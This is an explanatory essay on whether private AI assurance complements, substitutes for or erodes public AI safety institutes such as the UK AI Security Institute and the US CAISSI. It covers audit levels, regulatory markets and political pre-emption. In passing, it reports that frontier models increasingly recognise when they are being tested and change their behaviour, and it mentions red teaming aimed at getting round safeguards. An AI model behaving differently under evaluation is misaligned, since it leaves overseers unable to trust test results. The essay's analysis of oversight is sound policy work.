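# Private AI assurance and public AI safety institutes: complement, substitute or slow erosion

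## Who evaluates AI systems: public institutes, private assurers and nonprofits

AI assurance is the work of measuring and evaluating an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated expectations and communicating the result. Governments do part of this work. Since the end of 2023 Britain and the United States have each run a public institute that tests frontier models, the most capable AI models of their day, for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks. Companies and nonprofits also test, audit and certify AI. Their role would grow under a White House document that executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed in late September 2026. The six companies pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, and the administration signalled no regulation for now, as NPR reported in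 *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*.

### The vocabulary, through one release

Suppose a developer has trained a model and plans to release it next month. Its staff want to know whether the model could help an amateur break into a company's network, so they run an evaluation. An evaluation tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what its safeguards stop it from doing. In the simplest kind, testers give the model a fixed set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric that human experts wrote.

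Other kinds of evaluation take more work. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a public body, describes several. In an agent evaluation, testers give the model software tools and ask it to find a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. In red teaming, experts try to get harmful help from the model or get round its safeguards. A human uplift study compares people who attempt a task with the model's help against people who have only existing tools such as internet search. AISI increases its effort according to what it finds. Automated tests take a few days to run, a surprising result triggers one or two weeks of manual work, and a large jump in ability calls for full red teaming and perhaps an uplift study, which can take several weeks. A developer that gives outsiders only a few days before release will therefore get mostly the shallower,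 automated tests.

Suppose the same developer has published a safety policy in which it promises to run a hacking test before every release and to guard the model against theft. An audit independently checks such claims, and the developer's systems and practices, against stated criteria. The auditor reads test records, interviews staff and checks who can log in to which servers, but may never work with the model directly. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) notes that different services need very different access, from the inner workings of a system to only the relevant documents, and that providers often struggle to get the access they need.

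Certifiers go further and issue a document attesting that a product, process or organisation meets a published standard. Our developer could seek a certificate against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI work. Customers could learn from it that the developer has orderly procedures, but not whether the new model can break into networks. AISI thought the science was not mature enough for anyone to certify that a particular model is safe, and two years of further work have not obviously changed this. Evaluators and AI companies told NPR in autumn 2026 that their methods still fall far short of ensuring that AI systems always behave as people intend. They worry, among other things, that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

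Accreditation is a check on auditors and certifiers themselves. It formally recognises that they are competent, and in Britain UKAS, the national accreditation service, grants it. When the UK government surveyed the field in 2025, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for bodies that certify against ISO/IEC 42001, and no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. European Union law also provides for notified bodies, which are organisations, usually private, that member states designate to assess whether products meet legal requirements. An accredited certifier that lacks this designation can help a client prepare for the legal assessment but cannot perform it.

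### The public bodies

The British institute grew out of a government task force. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced it in October 2023, and he and his technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, launched it days later at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In a letter to a House of Lords committee, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (2023), Donelan called it the first state-backed organisation to focus on advanced AI safety for the public interest. Its first mission statement, in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2023), was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced models, do basic safety research and pass information between governments, companies and researchers.

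The institute's founders gave it no authority over developers. At the summit, 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to AISI's *Fourth progress report*, and testing has depended on the companies' consent ever since. techUK (2024), the British technology industry's trade association, told its members that the institute was not a regulator, that its results would give early warnings rather than label systems "safe" or "unsafe", and that developers would still decide whether to release their systems.

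The institute's original design left room for other evaluators. AISI wrote that it focused on severe risks where government has special expertise, especially national security, and on areas where it would not duplicate others' work. It listed independence from commercial interests as a benefit of outside evaluators, whether public or private. The advantage it claimed for state bodies alone was that they can bring national security information and expertise into a test.

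In February 2025 the institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute, keeping its initials. Legally, it is still a research organisation inside DSIT, with no founding statute of its own. It described itself this way on 30 November 2026, when it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), a briefing from its two directors on the growing risks of AI. Burnham responded by offering companies the institute's help with independent evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Companies may decline the offer.

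Vice-President Kamala Harris announced the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, on 1 November 2023, the first day of the Bletchley summit. The Department of Commerce set it up within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, to support duties that President Biden had assigned to the department by executive order. Its first tasks focused more on standards than the British institute's did. *AI Safety Summit*, in Infosecurity Magazine, listed standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and test environments for researchers to study new risks.

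The institute has changed its name twice. In 2025 the Trump administration relaunched it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). ASME's *Commerce Department Launches New Center to Guide AI Standards and Security* quotes the administration's complaint that earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and regulation. In September 2026 an executive order directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", and the institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). For now, the order defines the new term as the same technologies that the old one covered, as TechRadar pointed out in *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

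CAISSI is still part of NIST, within the Commerce Department, although the White House reportedly planned in October 2026 to move three senior CAISSI officials closer to itself. NIST's official page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes it as industry's primary government contact for testing. CAISSI leads unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, focusing on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also assesses rival states' AI systems and represents American interests against foreign regulation that Washington considers burdensome. Like AISI, it works through voluntary agreements, which NIST expects to include private evaluators as well as developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in 2026 that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for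 AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

The European AI Office supervises AI developers and can also evaluate their models, whereas AISI and CAISI only evaluate. Like them, the Office sits within a larger government body and has no legal personality of its own. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. But the EU's AI Act, a regulation that binds companies directly in every member state, charges the Commission with supervising the providers of general-purpose AI models, and the Commission does this through the Office. A developer that sells in Europe cannot opt out of that supervision.

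### The private side

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups, notes in *Strengthening the AI Assurance Ecosystem* that assurance providers may be fee-charging businesses or independent researchers from universities and civil society. Dividing the businesses further helps when comparing them with public bodies, because some mainly sell certificates and procedures and others mainly sell technical tests.

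BSI, the British Standards Institution, belongs with the certifiers. It is the UK's national standards body and also sells testing and certification around the world. It is a company under royal charter and has no shareholders, so the word "commercial" fits it because clients pay it fees, whoever owns it. On 14 October 2026 it launched three AI schemes, which Biometric Update described in *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*:

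- A conformity assessment for biometric systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as remote identification and emotion recognition. BSI reviews the technical documents, the provider's quality management and, where applicable, the model's capabilities and data. It holds accreditation for this work but was still seeking designation as a notified body at the launch, so the scheme runs as a pilot that prepares clients for the legal assessment.
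- A performance test for finished applications built on large language models, for example a bank's chatbot. BSI can measure whether answers are correct, consistent with the facts, relevant and free of toxic language.
- A risk management assessment for a single AI product, based on a NIST framework and the standard ISO/IEC 23894. A successful client receives a certificate, a technical report and the BSI Mark of Trust.

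BSI has many competitors. DEKRA, a German testing company, obtained accreditation from the Dutch Accreditation Council for the same three categories of biometric system and, like BSI, had announced no designation by October. SGS, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland sell different combinations of readiness checks, technical tests and voluntary certificates. Buyers need to check which of these they are getting, because neither a high score in BSI's chatbot test nor a Mark of Trust would satisfy the AI Act's requirements for a biometric system.

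METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an American organisation, is the best-known nonprofit evaluator. It studies, among other things, how far AI models can carry out long tasks on their own, and it has worked with models that developers had not yet released. It takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their products. SecureBio, also a nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Several evaluators have adopted AEF-1, a voluntary standard that sets minimum operating conditions for an evaluation and covers conflicts of interest. These groups publish findings but issue no certificates. The findings sometimes appear in full on the groups' own websites and sometimes only as a passage in the developer's "system card", the report that accompanies a new model.

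Vals AI is a for-profit American company that tests language models on tasks from fields such as law, finance and software engineering and publishes the rankings. It sells measurement, and its reputation depends on whether AI buyers find the results useful. Its methods have much in common with METR's, but it usually measures how well a model does a professional's job. Those results matter to a law firm choosing software, but only indirectly to a government worried about weapons.

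### Two markets under one name

These examples span two kinds of business that policy documents tend to call by the same name. One is assurance of ordinary AI systems in use, such as a tool for sorting job applications or a hospital's diagnostic software. The other is evaluation of frontier models for severe risks.

DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance goods and services in the UK, employed about 12,570 people and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what they produced less the cost of what they bought in). Frontier Economics, the consultancy behind the estimate, projected in *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* that the sector could reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at roughly the pace of the previous five years. A year later, the UK government raised the figure to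 more than £18.8 billion, on the condition that barriers to the wide adoption of AI come down. The higher figure rests on a projection of how much AI British firms will use, with assurance growing alongside it.

Of the 524 suppliers, only 84 were specialised assurance companies, mostly small, and they contributed £0.36 billion of the total. Another 225 were AI developers, 182 were diversified firms with other lines of business, and 33 were companies that had adopted AI and did assurance in-house. Nearly half the suppliers therefore build or use AI themselves, and the government acknowledged in 2025 that third-party providers make up a relatively small portion of the market. The suppliers sell consulting, training and procedures as well as technical tools. The specialised firms' main customers are in financial services, life sciences and pharmaceuticals. According to DSIT, most buyers want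 to protect their reputation.

Almost none of this is relevant to frontier evaluation. DSIT counted only providers of commercial services, which excludes nonprofits, universities and research organisations. A British counterpart of METR would therefore not appear in the count, and neither does AISI. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for government recognition of private verifiers, told NPR that the frontier field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Frontier evaluators' customers are the handful of companies that build such models. The £18.8 billion forecast for the market DSIT counted is therefore not evidence that private firms can do AISI's work or are about to take it over. The UK government made the same distinction when it described AISI's scope as the security risks of advanced AI, as opposed to assurance across the whole chain of firms that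 make and use AI.

Money and staff can move from the large market into the small one, where private assurers and public institutes both work. The British government's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund is meant to help assurance providers deal with highly capable systems. In September 2026 Anthropic chose Accenture, a general consulting firm, as the first embedded evaluator, an outside evaluator that works inside a developer with access to some internal systems.

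Partnership on AI urged governments to support the public institutes in assessing frontier systems, but it also asked policymakers to convene the parties and work out which kind of assurer is best at each kind of check. That division of labour is still unsettled, and people disagree about how the growth of private assurance affects public evaluation in the meantime. One view is that the two complement each other, because private assurers add capacity and specialised skill while public institutes contribute secret information, common methods and independence from the market. A second is that private assurance is a substitute, in that private services do what a public body did or would otherwise have done, and governments see less reason to build or pay for their own. A third is that public evaluation slowly erodes, as the institutes survive in name but gradually lose access, staff, purpose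 or influence.

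## The case that public and private evaluation complement each other

People who see public and private evaluation as complements agree that governments cannot do all the testing and that private assurers should not do it unsupervised. They disagree about who should test the models. Some want governments to run the most dangerous tests themselves. Others want governments to write the rules and private auditors to do nearly all the work. Still others would license private verifiers and let them compete for clients.

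### Dividing the work by risk

Other industries have already had to settle this question. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine audit regimes, counting evaluations as a kind of audit. The regimes, most of them American, include the certification of civil aircraft, the approval of medical software, audits of listed companies' accounts and cybersecurity checks on nuclear power plants.

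For each case, the researchers scored how uncertain and severe the risks are, how invasive a check has to be, how sensitive the information is, and how much a few companies dominate the market. They based the scores on rough proxies, such as the government security classification of documents for the sensitivity of information. They then compared the scores with the role public bodies play in writing the tests, collecting the evidence and judging it.

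Cybersecurity at nuclear plants scored high on potential harm, secrecy and market concentration. Public bodies there collect evidence alongside the operators' staff and judge it themselves. By contrast, private parties do most of the testing of radio devices, because a faulty device does relatively little harm, testers need access to few secrets, and manufacturers bring out too many kinds for a government laboratory to test each one.

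From this pattern Stein and colleagues drew three steps for deciding who should audit:

1. Ask how critical the audit is. If the risks are large or poorly understood, the check is difficult or the information is sensitive, the auditor should be a public body or someone whom a public body appoints. A company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
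2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. Give the work to the kind of auditor whose strengths match. Public bodies tend to be independent but slow to expand. Auditors whom the client selects can expand quickly but have a reason to be lenient, because they want the client to hire them again.

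For frontier AI, the answer depends largely on how much access to the model testers need. In a black-box test they see only the model's inputs and outputs, as an ordinary user does. In a white-box test they examine its internal workings, and gray-box access lies between the two. Stein and colleagues want public bodies directly involved in tests that concern critical risks such as threats to national security, require gray- or white-box access, and reveal sensitive information. The results of such tests can be dangerous, since a record of how experts got a model to help with a cyberattack could guide an attacker. Testers also use different methods, so these tests don't meet the condition for letting a company choose its own auditor.

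Governance audits examine a developer's procedures and records. Other industries have long used them, and they rarely uncover information that would harm the public if released. Stein and colleagues would let private firms conduct these audits, along with many security audits and black-box benchmarks. The public body would accredit the firms, set quality standards and impose consequences on firms that fail to meet them.

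In reply to the common objection that governments are too slow to test AI, Stein and colleagues argue that only a few companies can afford to train frontier models, so the number of audits may stay low enough for a less efficient public body to manage. They estimate that this body would need hundreds of full-time auditing staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. They reached this figure by scaling the staff of agencies in other high-risk industries to the size of the American generative AI industry, which they put at $25 billion in 2024, and by assuming that some tests would take up to a dozen people for a single threat. They call the estimate simplistic, and the same method would give a higher number for today's larger industry.

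The nine cases show who audits in each field, but not how well the audits work. Stein and colleagues assume that an arrangement suited to an industry's risks is also effective, so their steps are reasoned but untested. The steps still help show where people disagree, because someone who thinks catastrophic misuse is unlikely can accept all of them and leave most AI evaluation to private firms. Stein and colleagues themselves treat the severity of the risk as unsettled.

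### Private audits under public rules

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving private auditors most of the in-depth work too. The lead author, Miles Brundage, is at AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing. Several of his 47 co-authors belong to organisations, such as METR and UL Solutions, that test AI systems or other products and could gain work from the proposal.

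The paper's case against relying mainly on governments is practical. Frontier models change quickly, and auditing them takes specialists with long-term access to confidential systems. Most governments struggle to hire and keep enough of these specialists, or to adapt when a new kind of model appears. The paper presents this as a general observation and does not measure any particular institute. It credits AISI and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers fixed before release, but questions whether public testers could do such work at the scale and speed the industry requires.

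The scale is large because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies. An accurate audit of one model can still mislead. A company may guard its public chatbot well while its staff use a less restricted model, or it may loosen a filter a week after the test. Thieves who copy a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, can run it without the safeguards the auditors examined.

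No audit can check everything, so the paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much the auditors verified and how much they took on trust.

| Level | Length and access | What auditors still take on trust | Rough cost | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Most of what the company tells them | $300,000–600,000 | Possible already |
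| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; gray-box access, staff interviews, records of decisions | That the parts they sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving them | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access to all models, continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
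| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; adds hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | Very little, apart from unknown flaws in cryptography and entirely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

The paper's cost figures are rough guesses, and its dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment began soon after publication. It recommends AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and, in the near term, AAL-2 for the leading developers. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits.

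The levels differ in what an auditor can conclude. After an AAL-1 audit, an auditor might report that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack. After an AAL-2 audit, the auditor could report that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that managers followed the release rules. Neither auditor could rule out that the company had hidden a training run.

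Brundage and colleagues also have a political reason for preferring private auditors. Governments will in any case regulate AI, enforce the rules and set national security policy. If they also did the audits, a single institution would hold most of the power over AI oversight. Private auditors have different incentives and tend to fail in different ways, so they might catch something a government missed or preferred to overlook. The Trump administration's relaunch of the American institute somewhat supports this argument.

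But private auditors spread power only if they are independent of the developers. By the paper's own account, today's evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Moving audits out of government under those conditions could increase the power of the companies that the auditors are supposed to check.

The paper's remedy is a supervisor for the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after the Enron accounting scandal to oversee the auditors of companies listed in the United States. The AI version would be a nonprofit that could pay more than government salaries. It would set auditing standards, subject to final government approval, inspect auditors' work, and fine them or withdraw their accreditation. Several governments could have the power to appoint and remove its board members, many of whom would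 come from outside the AI and auditing industries. This design needs governments to approve and enforce standards, but not a public evaluation institute, so it would look much the same whether AISI kept testing models or stopped.

Brundage and colleagues nearly agree with Stein and colleagues about AAL-4, the top of the scale, where they expect audits to need governments for legitimacy, enforcement and national security information. The two groups disagree mainly about the long gray-box examinations at AAL-2. Stein and colleagues would reserve the critical ones for public bodies or auditors appointed by a public body, whereas Brundage and colleagues would give them to accredited private auditors. A private firm selected by the government could satisfy much of what both groups want, particularly since Brundage and colleagues also worry about letting companies choose their auditors.

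### Licensed competition

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) goes further and proposes that private firms do much of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield is an academic who has long worked on this model, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They published a revised version in a law journal in 2026.

Hadfield and Clark observe that legislators struggle to write technical rules for AI. Canada's toy safety rules specify how fast a flame may spread across a doll's fabric, but no comparable rule specifies what makes an AI system "fair" or "robust". Governments have mostly left that detail to private standards bodies. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, requires a company to set objectives and keep records but leaves the technical choices to the company. Hadfield and Clark think a more detailed industry standard would still be undemocratic, because engineers who mostly work for the affected companies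 would decide how much discrimination or danger the public should accept in return for efficiency.

In a regulatory market, the government sets the required outcome and private firms work out how to reach it. Suppose the government requires that AI used in hiring must not put protected groups at an unjustified disadvantage. To get a licence, a private regulator has to show that its methods achieve this. The law requires employers who use such AI to buy the services of a licensed regulator of their choice. The regulator may write detailed rules, monitor its clients and penalise violations, or it may build software that samples their decisions automatically. The government audits the regulators against the outcome it set. These audits matter only if it is ready to revoke the licence of a regulator whose clients keep missing the target.

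Regulators would compete for clients, but in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an earlier version of the proposal, they do not compete on how far they achieve public goals. That leaves matters such as price and technique. If the government failed to hold those goals fixed, companies could shop for the most lenient regulator. Critics of such markets point to credit-rating agencies, whose clients were the issuers of the securities they rated.

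The scheme depends on an outcome that governments can check. China's standard for generative AI requires developers to keep banks of test questions and sets numerical thresholds. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the sampled questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. Hadfield and Clark consider this clear guidance, though they say its effect on the quality and cost of the systems is unknown. A private regulator could easily apply such a test. However, a high refusal rate shows only that a safeguard works on the sampled questions, and a determined user may find others that get past it.

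Regulators are even harder to judge when the harms they are meant to prevent are severe and rare. A government can judge a bank's regulator by counting the fraudulent payments that the bank's AI approved. But a year without an AI-assisted biological attack would be weak evidence that a regulator of frontier models had done its job. The government would have to examine the regulator's tests instead, which takes the same expertise that governments hoped to obtain from the market. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets will not suit every circumstance.

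Fathom, which is funded by philanthropy and takes no donations from companies, has built its campaign on this model and calls the licensed bodies independent verification organisations (IVOs). Its *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* (2026) describes a version in which governments set safety and security requirements and license IVOs to check that AI products meet them. The main difference is that Hadfield and Clark would require companies to buy the service, while Fathom would attract developers with rewards such as a competitive advantage, protection from some lawsuits, and insurance cover.

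Those rewards have not yet created much of a market. Speakers at a workshop that Fathom held in February 2026 conceded that industry demand for independent assurance was too weak and that venture capitalists were hesitant. Bills to authorise IVOs were then advancing in American states, and legal protection might make developers more interested in assurance. But Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad shield from liability in return for a shallow audit by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off.

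Fathom also expects competition among IVOs to keep improving evaluations. That is possible, but a developer has a reason to pay for a more rigorous test only if customers, insurers or courts can tell it from an easy one. Otherwise the cheaper IVO wins the contract, and quality depends on how well the government enforces its minimum standard.

### What Britain has tried to build

Whichever version a government chose, private assurers would need reliable test methods and some proof of competence, and a public body would need to be able to check their work. Britain has started on the first two.

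Public institutes can develop tools that private assurers later reuse. AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes software for working with confidential data, have piloted secure enclaves for evaluation. In these sealed computing environments, an evaluator can test a model without seeing the developer's secrets, and the developer cannot see the evaluator's questions. Enclaves could help private assurers, because developers often refuse them access to protect confidential information. According to Brundage and colleagues, the partners have so far tried the method only on small systems that are not in production. Hadfield and Clark note that the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan also recommended that NIST support an "AI evaluations ecosystem".

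Proving that assurance providers are competent has turned out to be harder. In September 2025 the UK government compared three ways to raise the quality of third-party assurance: certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying particular processes such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It cited research suggesting that up to 38 per cent of AI governance tools may use metrics that could result in harm.

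The government decided that the market was too immature for accreditation to do much good. Assurance firms offer such different services that general requirements would be hard to write, and accreditors had few standards to check firms against. Process certification could imply a consensus on best practice that does not exist, and it takes time. In cybersecurity, certification under the Common Criteria, an established international scheme, takes six months to a year on average, and the cost has put many firms off.

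It therefore chose to begin with people. The government promised to convene a consortium of professional bodies and organisations that work on standards and accreditation, with these tasks for its first year:

- write a voluntary code of ethics for people who work in AI assurance
- help to develop a framework of the skills they need
- map what information assurers require from their clients for each type of service

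A scheme to certify or register professionals would come later, perhaps starting with auditors. The plan resembles Britain's approach to cybersecurity, where a national council sets standards of competence for the profession. The government also planned to open the first round of its AI Assurance Innovation Fund in spring 2026, because market incentives to invest in new assurance methods were weak.

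These policies could help a hospital or a bank find a competent assurer, but they do less for the oversight of frontier models. A code of ethics gives no public body the power to inspect an audit or to stop a careless auditor from working. British policy supported both public testing and private assurance, but the plan gave AISI no part in supervising private assurers or checking their work, even though DSIT wrote the plan and houses the institute.

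### Supervising tests at a distance

The complementary view assumes that a public body can supervise tests it no longer runs. Accounting offers some support, since the PCAOB inspects audits by private firms. Stein and colleagues also found that public bodies can rely more on generalists when they oversee a private market, because they assess auditors and processes. An agency that examines complex products itself needs many more specialists. At the US Food and Drug Administration, which assesses medical devices directly, specialists make up more than 70 per cent of auditing teams.

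The order in which public and private bodies take on this work seems to matter, however. In aviation, healthcare and nuclear cybersecurity, according to Stein and colleagues, public bodies first learned from continued access to companies' information. They could then write more standardised guidelines, and over time private auditors took on some of the public bodies' work. In frontier AI, the most important tests still lack standards, and each new generation of models may require new ones. A government that withdrew from testing now would be delegating the work to private auditors before it had learned what to require of them.

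Checking an AI audit is also harder than checking a financial one, because a model may change within days of the test, while last year's books can still be inspected. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor could repeat an audit with the same access to see whether the findings agree. The developer would then have to preserve the tested version, or the second auditor would have to work almost at the same time as the first. At the paper's prices, repeating one AAL-2 audit a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House document would cost roughly $6 million or more.

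A supervisor would also need its own access. AISI and its American counterpart test only by agreement, and authority over a private auditor would not give them the right to examine the models it had tested. Stein and colleagues recommend that governments mandate access to both developers' and auditors' information. They point out that those who learn most from inside a company do not always share what they learn, citing the auditors' conduct in the Enron scandal.

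The assumption is therefore plausible if the public body keeps enough skilled testers to repeat a sample of private audits and has a legal right to see what the auditors saw. Without those testers and that access, the public body could confirm that an auditor declared its conflicts of interest and filed its report on time, but it would have no good way to find out whether the auditor had tried hard enough to make the model misbehave.

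## The case that private assurance takes the place of public evaluation

A government could also decide that it doesn't need its own testers. If AI companies already pay outside auditors, a legislator can reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund a second set of tests. Some people would welcome this substitution and others fear it, but they often mean different things by it. Private assurance could replace the testing that AISI or CAISI does, or it could replace a law that a legislature would otherwise have passed.

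### Why some would welcome it

President Trump is the most prominent supporter of letting the industry check itself. After meeting technology executives at the White House on 29 September 2026, he told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing", according to ABP Live's *Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence’ AI Accord*.

The best argument for this position starts from the speed of AI development. Gillian Hadfield and Fathom's Andrew Freedman point out in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance* that AI companies hold much of the relevant technical knowledge as trade secrets and develop new systems in weeks or months, while regulators work in years. Private assurers can get closer to that knowledge and have a commercial reason to invent better tests. Hadfield and Freedman want government to keep a large role, but the same facts could be used to argue for a smaller one.

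Private oversight may also cost the public less. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, an economic model of how activists, companies and regulators interact, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but that self-regulation also causes delays. Those delays could matter a lot for a technology that changes as quickly as AI.

Public evaluators can also come under political pressure. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, cites two former government officials who said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the centre's findings could be altered or muted in deference to the technology industry. A president cannot give METR such an instruction, but METR depends on developers for access and so faces pressure from them.

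A supporter of substitution could add that closing the public institutes would sacrifice no legal power, because AISI and CAISSI test only by agreement.

### Why others fear it

Hadfield and Clark objected that industry standards let engineers make choices that belong to the public. Hadfield and Freedman call this a democratic deficit and extend the objection to developers' daily decisions about which risks to accept, whose data to train on and what their systems should optimise for. Suppose a model's answers would help both biology students and someone trying to make a weapon. An evaluator can measure both effects, but somebody still has to decide how much danger is acceptable given the benefit.

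Hadfield and Freedman argue that only governments can set minimum requirements that bind every developer, so that a careless company cannot undercut a careful one. In their view, only governments can also decide who is liable for harm, which insurers need to know to price AI risk, and license private verifiers or revoke their licences.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, worries more about the lack of power to compel companies. He told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power" over outside evaluators and can almost dictate terms to them. He wants the law to require third-party evaluations and to say how extensive they must be.

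These are good arguments against letting companies set the rules, but weaker ones for public testing. Nothing on Hadfield and Freedman's list requires a government to test models itself, and their proposal leaves the testing to IVOs. A legislature could answer the democratic objection and most of Kokotajlo's by setting safety thresholds and forcing developers to admit private testers, even if it then closed its institute.

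Public testers would still be useful for checking private ones, and they answer to elected representatives. When CAISI stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, members of Congress began asking why. METR has no comparable duty to explain itself to Congress. But the episode also shows that a public body, like a private one, can stop publishing what it finds.

### How private oversight could forestall public rules

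A legislature will pass such laws only if enough people want them. Political pre-emption occurs when voluntary private oversight lowers the demand for public regulation. (American lawyers also use "pre-emption" for federal law that overrides state law, which is a separate matter.) The argument has four steps:

1. Companies adopt voluntary oversight.
2. Voters and legislators conclude that the companies are dealing with the problem.
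3. They therefore give less support to public regulation.
4. Legislators pass a weaker law or none, and the public ends up less well protected than it would have been.

Voters could lose interest in regulation even if executives hire auditors because they sincerely want safer models. Some companies, however, do act with that effect in mind. Neil Malhotra, a political economist at Stanford, suggests in an article published by Stanford GSB (2019) that firms may go beyond what the law requires to signal that onerous regulation is unnecessary. In one of his examples, stock exchanges may ward off a government tax by adopting circuit breakers, rules that halt trading when prices fall sharply.

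Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested the middle step of the argument in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, using experiments on environmental policy. They studied how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary environmental programmes, in which firms promise to restrain their own behaviour. The conservation group Audubon helped them reach the activists.

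Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter government regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The result for officials is especially relevant because it suggests that people with professional experience of government respond in the same direction as ordinary voters.

Other research suggests the opposite. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* used two studies to test how company announcements about practices such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs affect public support for legislation. An announcement might reassure people that no law is needed, or it might alert them to a problem that the law should address. The results suggest that announcements can increase support.

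The two sets of findings may be compatible, because they concern different laws. Malhotra and colleagues asked whether a modest voluntary programme reduces support for much stricter rules. The work on forestry and eggs concerned laws that would make everyone adopt the practice a company had already chosen. Once a large food company sells only cage-free eggs, voters may find it easier to believe that other companies could do the same. Voluntary oversight might therefore make people more willing to support a law requiring the same oversight, but less willing to demand anything stricter.

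If AI follows the same pattern, developers who arrange their own audits could build support for a law requiring such audits while reducing support for government testing. This is a guess based on environmental politics, where people were judging clear, familiar practices. Few voters know what an AI evaluation involves, and a serious incident could change their minds faster than corporate promises could.

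Voluntary programmes can also affect how existing laws are enforced. Innes and Sam (2008), who studied an American programme for reducing pollution, note that companies may join in the hope of fewer environmental inspections. An AI developer could similarly seek less public testing without asking for a change in the law. It could tell AISI that its private auditor had already run the hacking tests and offer the institute less time to run its own.

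### When pre-emption leaves the public better off

Pre-emption can be beneficial. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) presents an economic model in which consumers must pay to organise, hire experts and lobby before they can enter politics. Companies can prevent a campaign for regulation by improving their own conduct until the campaign is no longer worth its cost to consumers.

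Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a law to cut a factory's emissions would be worth 30 to the people who live nearby, and that campaigning for it would cost them 10. They would campaign, for a net gain of 20. Now suppose the factory's owners voluntarily make cuts worth 21 to the residents. The law would add only 9, less than the cost of campaigning, so the residents don't campaign. They gain 21 instead of 20, and the owners avoid both the stricter limit and a political fight. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which self-regulation leaves some people better off and nobody worse off, counting the costs of influencing policy.

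They also studied toxic chemical releases in the United States. Using membership of conservation groups as a measure of how likely regulation was, they found that companies reduced their releases as the threat of regulation grew. In this account, companies restrain themselves because they expect something worse if they don't. A government that rules out regulation in advance removes one of their reasons to do much voluntarily.

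The bargain also depends on the public knowing what the private measures are worth. If the owners' cuts are worth only 5 but the residents believe they are worth 21, the residents still don't campaign, and they end up 15 worse off than if they had. People can compare the quantities of toxic chemicals released from year to year, but outsiders have a much harder time judging whether an AI audit was thorough, especially if they never see the report. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* argues that the benefits of crowding out public regulation depend on companies making a genuine effort, and that these benefits may be smaller than those of government regulation.

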